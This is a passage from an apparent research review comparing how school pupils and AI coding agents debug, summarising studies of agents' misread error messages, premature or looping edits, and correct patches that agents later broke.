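The largest count of misreadings by coding agents comes from a Terminal-Bench study that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026. They paired three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) with seven models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B) and ran each of the 21 combinations on the same 89 tasks. After they removed runs that broke off for technical reasons, 1,794 remained, of which 1,184 had failed.

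Starting from a model's draft labels, the two annotators looked for the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the step that determined the failure. They then assigned the error one of nine root causes, based on what triggered it rather than how the run ended.

| Group | Root cause | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | Acts on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
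| Epistemic | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Output misreading | Misinterprets a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Ignored signal | Continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
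| Competence | Capability limitation | Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | Meets an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | Fits none of the above | 0.6% |

"Epistemic" here means that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. On these figures, misreading was responsible for about 52 of the 1,184 failures, and false premises were seven times as common. However, one of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows that these counts depend heavily on where the annotators drew the line between misreading and false premises.

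### The "sudo: not found" run

In this run, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the MiniSWE scaffold had to set up a directory, `/srv/shared`, with certain access rules. It began with `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`. On Linux, `mkdir` creates a directory and `sudo` runs another command with administrator rights. The command failed with `sudo: not found`, which means the computer has no program called sudo. The agent took the error to mean that it lacked administrator rights.

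The agent then tried `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, where the second command creates a user group, and got the same message about `sudo`. With `&&` between two commands, the second runs only if the first succeeds, so `mkdir` must have created the directory the agent needed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory.

The agent then tried the same thing under `/tmp`, drew the same conclusion from the same message, and eventually built the directory inside its home directory. It checked the access rules there and found them in place, but the directory was in the wrong location. The check also showed that root, the administrator's account, owned the directory, so the agent probably had full rights from the start.

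Zhao and colleagues label this a false premise, because the agent assumed that a missing `sudo` meant a lack of permission. Their definition of output misreading fits at least as well, since the agent misinterpreted an error message three times in a row. The false premise label is still defensible because the agent had assumed before its first command that it would need `sudo` to write to `/srv`, and it never checked which account it was using. An annotator limited to one cause can pick either the mistaken belief or the misreading that supported it.

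The 4.4% may therefore understate how often agents misread output. The figure would be about 35% if every false premise had begun with a misreading, but that is certainly too high, because an agent can assume something without having seen any output about it. The published percentages do not show where the true share lies between these two figures. They also exclude misreadings that agents recovered from, since the annotators assigned causes only to the decisive errors of failed runs.

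Agents and novices can also misread the absence of a message. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 with Terminus2 ran a command that should have moved it into a project's repository, but the command left it where it was and printed nothing. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong directory before Git, the program that manages the repository, reported that there was no repository there. A pupil makes a similar mistake by assuming that a program is right because it runs without an error.

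The misread `sudo` message was short, common and accurate. A novice might misread such a message because they didn't know a word in it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could very probably have explained it if asked. The agent's difficulty seems closer to inert knowledge, which a person has but doesn't use when needed, than to the missing vocabulary that Marceau and colleagues found. A simple check would be to ask the same model to explain the message outside the task.

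### Responding to an error signal

Zhao and colleagues also looked at whether agents responded to visible signs of trouble. Such signs appeared in about the same proportion of successful and failed runs, 74% and 72%. But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. The last two figures presumably cover only the runs in which a sign appeared, since 92% is more than 74%.

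This makes failure to respond look far more common than the 4.1% for ignored signals. The two figures are compatible because the 4.1% counts only runs in which ignoring the evidence was the decisive error. If an agent first acts on a false premise and later disregards a warning, the table lists the run under false premise.

The gap between 92% and 37% partly reflects how the runs turned out. An agent that has made a real error usually has to respond to some sign of it to succeed, so successful runs would show a high rate whatever the agents' general habits. In failed runs, the first visible sign also tended to come late, and some agents had no chance to respond in time. The figures do show that failed agents did not generally lack error signals, but not whether an agent that failed to respond had misunderstood the signal or had understood it and carried on. Gale and Sentance's logs have the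 same limitation for pupils.

### Which messages models can use

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested how much compiler messages help language models. They asked 16 models, ranging from 135 million parameters to 70 billion (Llama 3.3), to write C programs for 699 tasks. Each model first had a single attempt. The researchers then passed any compiler error back to the model and let it try again, up to five attempts in total.

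With the compiler's error messages, the share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 went from 92.0% to 99.9%, leaving one task unsolved. The smallest model went from 2.9% to 12.7%, so it could do little with the messages. On the tasks where the compiler helped most, total errors fell from 948 to 334, though some types fell much more than others.

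| Type of error | What the model has to work out | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined reference | The message names a function that does not exist, often the main one that every C program needs | 86.8% |
| Syntax error | The message gives the line with the faulty code | 75.5% |
| Missing code | The message is ambiguous, but the conversation shows that the model supplied no code | 66.5% |
| Wrong language | The program is in Python or another language, and the compiler treats it as faulty C | 43.6% |
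| Formatting error | The model has mixed explanatory text with the code, and the compiler tries to read both as C | 35.7% |

Kjellberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to how clearly the error message indicates a fix. A model that has written Python instead of C gets C syntax errors, and correcting them line by line will not help. It has to infer that the whole program is in the wrong language. Exercise 4 requires a smaller inference of the same kind, because the comparison fails on line 4 but the cause is a value stored on line 2.

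There are other possible explanations. The models that ignored the original instruction to write in C may have been weaker and therefore worse at every kind of repair. Kjellberg and colleagues also did not test retries without the message, so some of the improvement may come from having five attempts instead of one. With more attempts, a model could succeed by guessing, just as a tinkering pupil sometimes hits on the right syntax.

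Programs that compiled were not necessarily correct. When the researchers examined the solutions to three tasks by hand, they found that the models produced fewer failures with the compiler, but not significantly more fully correct programs. A compiler message can help a model write code that compiles, but it contains no information about what the program should do.

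## Editing without a theory of the fault

A random edit is a change made without a hypothesis about why it should work. Researchers have to infer from the surrounding log entries whether an edit was random, which is difficult because several sensible ways of debugging also produce small, quick or unsuccessful changes. The table compares these kinds of edit, using the program that should print the volume of a box.

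| Behaviour | Example | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit | Putting quotation marks around `depth`, then brackets, then quotation marks again | Several changes in a row, with nothing between them that could help to choose the next one. Failed changes stay in the program or come back later. |
| Deliberate experiment | Moving `depth = 25` to the top to see whether the error message disappears | One change and then a run. The debugger keeps the change if the prediction holds and otherwise undoes it. |
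| Diagnostic print statement | Adding `print(height, width, depth)` above line 5 to see which numbers the program multiplies | A change that affects only what appears on the screen. The next edit concerns one of the displayed values, and the extra line later disappears. |
| Systematic search through candidate fixes | Trying `depth = 25` in each possible position, from the bottom up | The candidates form a recognisable list. Each one gets a run, and none comes up twice. |
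| Rerunning unchanged code | Pressing run again | Two identical copies in a row. This is informative only if the result can vary, for example because the program uses random numbers or different input. |

These signs are more reliable for a series of edits than for a single one. A pupil who puts quotation marks around `depth` may be acting on a wrong hypothesis, such as that all names need them. If the pupil then tries brackets and goes back to the quotation marks, guessing becomes more likely. Like the researchers who study agents, Gale and Sentance measure random editing indirectly, by counting things it tends to produce, such as new errors and repeated attempts. These can have other causes too.

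### Pupils' edits and reruns

When pupils in Gale and Sentance's study changed a program between successive runs, the median change was two characters. Of the 73 pupils, 95% introduced at least one new error, and 97% made at least one change that had no effect on the program's correctness. More pupils added a logical error (81%) than fixed an original one (77%).

A single instance was enough to count, so the 95% means that nearly every pupil added an error at some point, but it is little guide to how often. The 97% includes harmless edits, such as the changes to spaces or blank lines that 88% of pupils made. These changes can make a program easier to read, but few pupils seem to have made them for that reason, since only three added a comment and 66% made pointless changes to print statements.

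The median edit of two characters is also weaker evidence of guessing than it appears, because many correct repairs in these exercises were just as small. Adding a missing quotation mark or changing a single equals sign to a double one takes one character.

Exercise 5, a two-player game of rock, paper, scissors, needed a two-character repair of this kind. Line 16 had `elif` with no condition after it. In Python, `elif` means "otherwise, if" and needs a condition, while `else` covers all remaining cases and needs none, so changing `elif` to `else` would have fixed the line. On her eighth run, a pupil whom Gale and Sentance call Beth deleted the whole line instead.

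The program now ran, but the next line, which names Player 2 as the winner, had become part of the branch above it. In that branch, the program recorded Player 1 as the winner and then immediately replaced the name with Player 2. It could no longer correctly announce a win for Player 2. Beth did not restore the missing line in the rest of her 32 runs, and she rated her performance as extremely good.

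Deleting a line can be a good experiment because it shows whether the line causes the error message. Beth may have reasoned this way, but someone running an experiment would normally then ask what the deleted line was for and replace it. Her edit fits a theory about the error message, though not one about how the program should choose a winner.

In the study, 4,809 runs (67% of the total) repeated the previous program unchanged. About half of these reruns were of programs that had stopped with an error, and running them again could not change the error message. The other 2,526 were of programs that ran to the end, and 86% of those came from exercise 5.

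Rerunning exercise 5 can make sense, since the program picks both players' moves at random and a pupil who wants to check all nine combinations has to run it many times. Gale and Sentance think the pupils ran it too quickly to check the output, because only 265 reruns of working programs came more than five seconds apart. However, the output is three short lines, which some pupils could have read in less time. By a rough calculation, repeated runs of this one program account for about 30% of all runs in the study, so the 67% is a poor measure of aimless behaviour in general.

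### Agents that edit early

Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of agents has the advantage that nearly every agent attempted every task. They downloaded 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Three agents lacked some runs because of timeouts or technical problems. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025.

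Mehtiyev and Assunção gave each step one of 13 labels according to what the agent did and what happened next. Clean edits and edits followed by a syntax error get different labels, as do passing and failing tests. The labels let researchers check whether an agent read, edited and tested in a sensible order without going through thousands of trajectories by hand.

On the Django bug django-15863, GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors, while Claude 4 Sonnet made a single edit. By comparison, GPT-4 appears to have been tinkering, but it may have known what it wanted to change and failed to write the change correctly. The agents also used different editing tools, as Mehtiyev and Assunção point out, and some tools may make such errors more likely.

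Another pair of runs shows why repeated failed edits are not enough to identify guessing. Two agents each took 32 steps on a task from the astronomy library Astropy. The GPT-4 agent edited the code at the first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end. The Kimi K2 agent looked through the code first, then also made a series of failed edits, but eventually got a test to pass and solved the task.

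Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of +0.68). Agents also tended to solve fewer tasks when they spent more of their first ten steps editing (−0.78). An agent with Claude Opus 4.5 first edited after 9.4 steps on average, whereas one with Claude 3 Opus typically edited immediately.

These correlations compare whole agents, and the agents that waited also tended to have better models. They do not show that Claude 3 Opus would have solved more tasks if someone had made it wait. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model with and without a required period of reading.

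Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each of six agents they examined more closely started editing at about the same point in every task. Claude 3 Opus began immediately whether the developers' fix was long or short, and an agent with Claude 4 Sonnet waited about nine and a half steps. If agents waited until they had a hypothesis, the delay would probably vary. However, the comparison measured a task's complexity by the size of the developers' patch, which the same study shows is a poor guide to difficulty. Twelve tasks that needed ten changed lines or fewer went unsolved by all 19 agents. An agent could therefore have waited longer on confusing tasks without the comparison showing it.

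### Why failed runs look longer

If struggling agents tinker, their failed runs should be longer than their successful ones. Early results seemed to confirm this. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three agents, whose models included Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. The researchers suggested that stopping long runs early could save computation.

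Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern when they compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful ones. For all 19 agents, the failed runs were longer, by 14% to 112%. But agents fail mostly on hard tasks, where every agent also took more steps, so the extra length might come from the task rather than from anything the agent did wrong.

To hold difficulty fixed, they compared the average length of successful and failed runs within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. This reversed the result. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

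Both results can be true at once, as an invented example with two agents and three tasks shows:

| Task | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 steps, solved | 30 steps, solved |
| Medium | 30 steps, failed | 40 steps, solved |
| Hard | 40 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

The stronger agent takes more steps than the weaker one, and harder tasks add steps for both. Each agent's failures were longer on average than its successes. The weaker agent's failures average 35 steps and its one success took 20, while the stronger agent's failure took 50 and its successes average 35. These averages don't show that agents fail because they take too long. On the medium task, the only one where the agents had different results, the successful run took 40 steps and the failed one took 30.

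The reversal shows that length alone cannot identify an agent that is guessing. It does not show that taking more steps helps, because comparing agents on the same task brings back the differences between the agents. The content of the steps may be more informative. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of why agents fail after reaching the right code, found that "confused thrashing" was more common in longer failed runs. The correlation with length was 0.34, so many long failures did not fit that description.

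### Newer agents that keep reading

Studies of models from 2026 point to a different problem. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified by Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and both models and GLM-5 in OpenCode. They wrote fixed rules to detect patterns that might indicate trouble and applied them to every run. Four of the rules concern searching and editing.

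| Pattern | Rule | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test between them | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Re-read churn | The same file read at least 3 times within 10 actions, with no edit to it between the reads | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Redundant search | The same search made at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
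| Tool oscillation | At least two cycles in which the agent reads a file, makes an edit that fails or that it later overwrites, and reads the file again | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Of these patterns, tool oscillation is the closest to a pupil's tinkering, but it was rare. The search loop was the most stable sign of failure. An agent in a search loop does nearly the opposite of what a mover does, because it keeps gathering information without changing anything. It does not resemble a stopper either, because it has not given up.

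*Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026), which tested agents that saw code as images, describes an extreme example. The task was to add a function to the plotting library Matplotlib. One agent found the right files, then spent 121 steps and 2.75 million tokens mostly rereading the code around where the function belonged, and never produced a patch. Another agent found the same files, read a little, inserted the function and began testing.

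Most runs with a search loop succeeded. Shu and colleagues' counts imply that 34% of them failed, compared with 22% of runs without a search loop. Stopping every run with a search loop would therefore have stopped about two successful runs for every failed one.

Task difficulty explains part of this modest gap. Search loops appeared in 34% of runs on tasks that people judged to take less than 15 minutes, and in 68% of runs on tasks judged to take more than an hour. If successful and failed runs had search loops equally often at each level of difficulty, the mix of tasks alone would still put loops in about 44% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones, which accounts for roughly six of the fifteen points between the two groups. Finer levels of difficulty might account for more.

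Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Search loops appeared in 65% of runs and were again more common in failures, but tool oscillation was slightly more common in successes. There is therefore little evidence that these agents fail by tinkering, and what exists is weak.

These results are consistent with the finding that agents do better when they read before editing. Waiting about nine steps to edit is very different from editing immediately, and a search loop can occur anywhere in a run, including after several edits. Too little reading and too much can both accompany failure. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) addresses both problems, advising agents to look for the cause after a few failed attempts at the same edit and to try a broad search only once or twice before changing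 strategy.

Counting actions has a further weakness, because agents with similar success rates can behave differently. The largest study of this kind, Badertdinov and Golubev's *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that takes its tasks from recent activity in software projects. It compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other, on six measures that included the number of actions, the share spent on searching and reading, and the number of tests. Fifty-eight of the pairs differed reliably on at least three measures. When the study compared two halves of a single agent's runs, it found such differences less than 1% of the time.

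On one task from a library for YouTube Music, Claude Opus 5 averaged 67 actions, 25 of which were searches or reads. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged fewer than 12 actions, about five of them searches or reads. Both solved the task in all five of their runs. Sol sometimes read 800 lines of a file with one command, whereas Opus made many narrow searches. A rule that flags ten reads in a row could catch Opus and miss Sol even if both had read the same code. Similarly, an agent that edits after two reads may still have formed a hypothesis first.

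Badertdinov and Golubev also varied how much reasoning effort Claude Opus 4.8 used in Claude Code. The average run grew from 31 actions at the lowest of four settings to 54 at the highest. More than half of the added actions were searches and reads. Edits rose from 5.4 to 8.3 per run, and the number of tests hardly changed.

The extra effort did not seem to go into aimless activity at the end of a run. Badertdinov and Golubev counted the actions after the agent's last apparently successful edit or passing test, and this number stayed at about six. However, the measure misses anything earlier in the run, so an agent that made ten useless edits before a good one would do no worse on it. They also counted failed commands that the agent immediately repeated unchanged, which is the nearest equivalent to a pupil rerunning a faulty program. If a command fails twice in a row, the second failure counts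 as one repetition, but trying a different command in between resets the count, so a tinkerer who alternated between two bad ideas would score zero.

The study did not examine the models' reasoning, so it cannot show whether an edit was based on a hypothesis. It is about 400 times larger than Gale and Sentance's study but has the same limitation.

Newer agents still damage working code, as pupils do. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks, nearly all of which involved adding features to a numerical computing framework. Claude Opus 4.7 broke at least one existing test on 16% of tasks, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Depending on the agent, 44% to 65% of failed runs broke an existing test. These figures describe only the final code, so they leave out errors that an agent introduced and then removed. They also don't show whether the harmful edits were guesses,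 since a well-reasoned change can have an unforeseen side effect.

### Repeated repair attempts

A simpler kind of experiment gives a model one faulty program and repeated attempts to fix it. The model has no project to explore, so it can do little except edit. Later attempts should remain useful if the model works out something new from each failure, but should quickly become less useful if it is only producing variants.

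In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each model wrote a program and could then revise it up to five times. For most models, the effectiveness of an attempt fell by 60% to 80% within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn modelled the decline as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, t is the number of further attempts and λ is the rate of decline. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ was 0.77, so each attempt was a little less than half as effective as the one before, and after three further attempts about a tenth of the original effectiveness remained.

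Part of any such decline comes from selection, because the problems still unsolved at the fourth attempt are likely to be harder. But Adnan and Kuhn also tried erasing the history at a chosen point and giving the model only the original problem, while keeping the total number of attempts the same. All nine models improved with at least one of the two restart points, although the earlier restart made the result slightly worse for two of them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from solving 72.6% of the problems to 82.3%. Selection cannot explain these gains, so the failed attempts in the history probably made some models less likely to try something different.

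The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 94% of the problems on its first attempt and the rest by its second, which left no decline to measure. But later work has found a similar pattern with other models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and most of the improvement came in the first two rounds of repair. The models often fixed errors caused by undefined names, where the error message includes the name. They had most trouble with failed assertions, where the message may show only that a condition was false and the model has to work out why.

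*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports the same limit of about two rounds for a group of models that included GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. After that, the models returned to the same places in the code and made similar changes. This is the closest description of tinkering in the studies of newer models. More reasoning did not help, and it made the results worse for most models because they ran out of tokens before writing any code. Badertdinov and Golubev, by contrast, saw Claude Opus 4.8 use additional effort to read more of the project, which a model can't do when it is given only one short program.

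In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in 800 solutions to programming-contest problems, some correct and some faulty. The models had almost no information to guide their edits. At each turn, the model saw only the current program, with no test results or record of its earlier changes. In one version of the experiment it rewrote the whole program, and in the other it replaced a single passage.

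The models often tried to fix programs that were already correct. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from a correct program and replaced one passage at a time, it introduced a fault in 29% of the turns that began with a correct version, and repaired only 6% of the faulty versions. Rewriting the whole program did less damage. When the starting program was faulty, Gemini's rewrites repaired faulty versions slightly more often than they broke correct ones (10% against 7%).

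In many runs, the model ended up in a cycle of making a change, reversing it and then making it again. The model could not remember earlier versions, and in this part of the experiment it always gave the same answer to the same input, so once it returned to an earlier version, it repeated everything that had followed. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a faulty one. Coding agents usually keep a record and can run tests, so they should escape such cycles more easily, unless the scaffold has removed the relevant part of the record.

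Before replacing a passage, the models wrote an explanation of the supposed bug, but the experiment gave them no way to test it. Something less specific than this explanation seems to have influenced whether they edited at all. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that distinguished programs it confidently judged to be faulty from those it confidently judged to be sound. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing both correct and faulty programs.

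## Abandoning a correct hypothesis or a correct fix

A debugger can be right about a bug and still fail to repair it. In the box program, the correct hypothesis is that Python reaches line 2 before `depth` has a value. A pupil could have this idea and lose the benefit of it in several ways:

- Dropping a correct diagnosis before testing it. The pupil suspects the order of the lines, decides that a misspelt name is more likely and never moves anything.
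- Undoing a correct edit. The pupil moves `depth = 25` to the top, sees no improvement and moves it back.
- Damaging a correct edit with a later one. The pupil moves the line and gets the right answer, then changes the line to `depth = "25 cm"` to show the unit. The program now stops at the multiplication, because `depth` is text.

Program snapshots and patches can reveal that a correct edit was undone or damaged, because the correct code appears in one version but not in a later one. An untested diagnosis leaves no trace in the code. Researchers can find it only in what the novice or agent said or wrote at the time, so they have much less evidence about abandoned diagnoses.

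### Pupils who undid correct changes

In their study of 73 pupils, Gale and Sentance found that 84% reverted an earlier change at least once. Careful debuggers also undo failed experiments, so this is not a bad sign in itself. But 45% of pupils reverted a correct change, putting back an error they had already fixed. These 33 pupils did this in 43 of the 322 attempts, so at least 23 of them did it in only one exercise.

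The editor saved programs only when pupils ran them, so in every reversal counted here, the pupil had run the program with the correct change and seen Python's response before undoing the change.

That response can be misleading when a program has two faults. The box program originally had a missing quotation mark on line 6 as well as the lines in the wrong order. Suppose a pupil reading from the top notices the problem with `depth` and moves the line. Python reports "bad input on line 6", as before. The correct change seems to have achieved nothing, so a pupil who keeps only the changes that help will undo it. When the pupil later adds the quotation mark, Python reports an error about `depth`, but the pupil may not move the line again because that seems to have failed already.

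In this case the line number can help, because a message about line 6 is no evidence about line 2. Leandro, the pupil who added a stray colon after `if`, had no such clue because the wrong equals sign was on the same line (`if age > 21 or computing_degree = "yes":`).

| Colon after `if` | Equals sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Single | "bad input on line 6" |
| Yes | Double | "bad input on line 6" |
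| No | Single | "bad input on line 6" |
| No | Double | The program runs, although it still has logical errors |

A pupil who starts in the top row, tries one change at a time and undoes every change that leaves the error message the same will never reach the bottom row, because each of the two necessary changes looks useless without the other. A tinkerer who leaves failed changes in place has a better chance than this more methodical pupil. An error message that marked the exact position would probably solve the problem, because Python would stop at the colon first, and then at the equals sign once the colon was gone.

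It is unclear how many of the 43 attempts this explains, because Gale and Sentance's categories do not separate reversals that followed an unchanged message from other reversals. The exercises also stated the number of errors, so pupils had some reason to expect that one correct change would not be enough, though that number did not include errors they had added themselves. Gale and Sentance mention another explanation, from Liu and colleagues' study of pupils playing a debugging game. Those pupils also undid correct changes, and Liu and colleagues thought the pupils had not understood the program well enough before they started.

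### Agents that edit the right functions and still fail

Coding agents often reach the right part of a project and fail anyway. In *Coherence Collapse*, published in March 2026, Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 trajectories from three scaffolds (SWE-Agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent) and seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models of different sizes). Of these, 9,500 were on SWE-bench Verified and the rest were on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

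For each run, Kim and colleagues compared the files and functions the agent opened and edited with those the reference patch changes. They divided the number of correct functions the agent edited by the number in the reference patch. If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edits one of them and three others, the score is 0.5. They required a score of at least 0.5 to say that an agent "edited the right functions", so such an agent may have missed up to half of them.

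The detailed analysis of failures covers only SWE-Agent. On SWE-bench Verified, it had 1,607 failed runs with enough data to compare. In 43% of them, the agent did not open the right files, did not see the right functions, or saw those functions but edited something else. In the other 914 (57%), it edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch.

Kim and colleagues sorted these 914 runs with fixed rules based on how much of the reference patch's text appears in the agent's edits and how often the agent edited the right file.

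| Label | Runs | Share of the 914 | Share of all 1,607 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing: at least three edits to the right file, without settling on the right change | 266 | 29.1% | 16.6% |
| Near-correct corrupted: edits that share more than half of their text with the reference patch, which the agent later overwrote or broke | 97 | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Wrong logic in the right place | 302 | 33.0% | 18.8% |
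| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| Incomplete fix | 72 | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| No edit to the right file with the standard editing command | 16 | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The labels are rough. For example, "wrong function" appears in a group selected for editing the right functions. Kim and colleagues combine confused thrashing and near-correct corrupted as "coherence collapse", and small changes to the rules moved the combined share from 36% to 56% of the 914 runs. But when a second researcher labelled 100 of the runs by hand, the labels agreed well with the rules on the broad categories (0.80). Where they differed, the researcher had labelled the run as coherence collapse and the rules had not, so the rules may undercount it.

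Kim and colleagues describe coherence collapse as reaching correct code and then overwriting or thrashing it. For confused thrashing, however, "correct code" means only the correct place. None of the agent's edits has to be right, and most had little text in common with the reference patch. The 17% is therefore closer to a measure of tinkering than of abandoned fixes.

In one of the thrashing runs, GPT-5 gave up on the right place in the code without ever having written the right fix there. The task, django-11848, concerned dates with two-digit years. Django always read 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999, but the rule should depend on the current year, so that in 2026 "70" means 2070. GPT-5 found the right lines and replaced them with code that dealt with months and days. It then rewrote the year code without adding the missing rule. Its next two edits failed because they tried to replace text that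 its earlier edits had removed. The final patch changed an unrelated file.

### Correct patches that agents destroyed

The 97 near-correct runs are better evidence of lost fixes, though many are also doubtful. Kim and colleagues compared each agent's best intermediate edit with the reference patch, block by block. Five edits matched the patch exactly apart from spacing, 25 nearly matched, 66 partly matched, and one did not match.

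In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 correctly edited the first of the two places that the reference patch changes. At the second, 22 steps later, it wrote the right condition but also added an unnecessary reference to another object, and the tests failed. Kim and colleagues count this as a correct edit spoiled by a later one, but the agent never had a complete repair, since the first edit fixed only one of the two places.

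The five exact matches do not have this problem. In django-15277, the model Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from adding a length check to a text field that had no maximum length. At turn 34 it wrote the same fix as Django's developers. Fourteen steps later it tried the same fix again by replacing a larger passage of code, and accidentally deleted a line that text fields needed. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

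Long runs do not seem to be the main cause of the damage. When Kim and colleagues divided the 914 runs into quarters by length, the rate of "near-correct corrupted" stayed at about 10 to 11% in every quarter, unlike the rate of "confused thrashing". The median gap between the good edit and the harmful one was six steps. If agents damaged good edits because the scaffold had removed earlier findings from a long record, the rate should have been higher in long runs. Kim and colleagues suspect overconfident refinement, but they did not test this.

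A scaffold could protect a correct patch with a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of any version that passes the tests. To see whether this would have helped, Kim and colleagues went back to the finished runs, extracted the five patches identical to the developers' own, and submitted them to the benchmark. All five passed, as expected, which confirms that the agents had found correct solutions before they failed the tasks.

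The five runs make up 0.3% of the 1,607 failures. If all 25 near matches were also correct, the figure would be 1.9%. Kim and colleagues tried to test the near matches too, but errors in reconstructing the patches made the results unusable. Even 1.9% may be too low, since a patch can pass the hidden tests without looking like the reference patch.

Kim and colleagues also did not run any agents with checkpoints. A working version would be harder to build, because they relied on the benchmark's hidden tests. In ordinary use, a scaffold has the project's existing tests, which often pass before the bug is fixed and so can't show whether an edit fixed it. Someone would have to write a test that correctly reproduces the bug. Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after every relevant edit could increase the number of test runs by a factor of 10 to 40.

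### Testing every patch along the way

A more direct way to find lost fixes is to test every version of the agent's patch. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) did this in *Termination Lag* with five models, mostly in the OpenHands scaffold. A program between the agent and the model saved the current patch after every step. The researchers ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct patch only after the run ended, so the results could not affect what the agent did.

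The study by Cim and colleagues came out in November 2026 and includes recent commercial models. For six combinations of model and benchmark, they report what happened in the runs that produced a correct patch at any point. The "first patch" is the state of the code after the agent's first edit to the project's source.

| Model and benchmark | First patch already correct | Stays correct to the end | Breaks, then correct again | Ends incorrect |
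|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 82% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 66% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 48% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Seed-OSS, SWE-bench Pro | 38% | 79% | 17% | 4% |

These percentages exclude runs that never reached a correct patch, which makes the agents look better than they are. Qwen3-Coder solved only 44% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so its first patch was correct in about 36% of all its runs. Small differences between the rows mean little, because Cim and colleagues ran each task only once and Seed-OSS solved few tasks.

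In all six cases, agents that broke a correct patch repaired it more often than not. Looking only at final patches would therefore miss most of these breaks. For example, Laguna-XS.2 broke a correct patch in 39% of the relevant runs on the multilingual benchmark, but ended with an incorrect one in 8%.

Lost patches can still account for a noticeable share of failures. Laguna-XS.2 solved 48% of the multilingual tasks. If those successes were 92% of the runs that reached a correct patch, then about 52% of all runs reached one and about 4% lost it, which is roughly 8% of the runs that failed. The same calculation gives about 1% for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are above the 0.3% that Kim and colleagues could prove, probably in part because Cim and colleagues counted any patch that passed, not only copies of the reference patch. The models and scaffolds also differed.

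The agents' figures are not directly comparable with the 45% of pupils who reverted a correct change, because they measure different things. The 45% includes every pupil who brought back an error they had corrected, even if the program had other errors or the pupil later fixed it again, whereas an agent's patch counted only if it had solved the whole task.

### Why agents keep working after a correct patch

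GPT-6 Luna typically made its first source edit at step 9, which was also the median step for its first correct patch. In successful runs, it then continued for a median of six more steps, or 36% of the run. It spent 55% of its steps after the fix on checks such as running tests, 22% on reading and searching, and 5% on further source edits. Claude Haiku 5.5 continued for a median of ten steps on the same benchmark.

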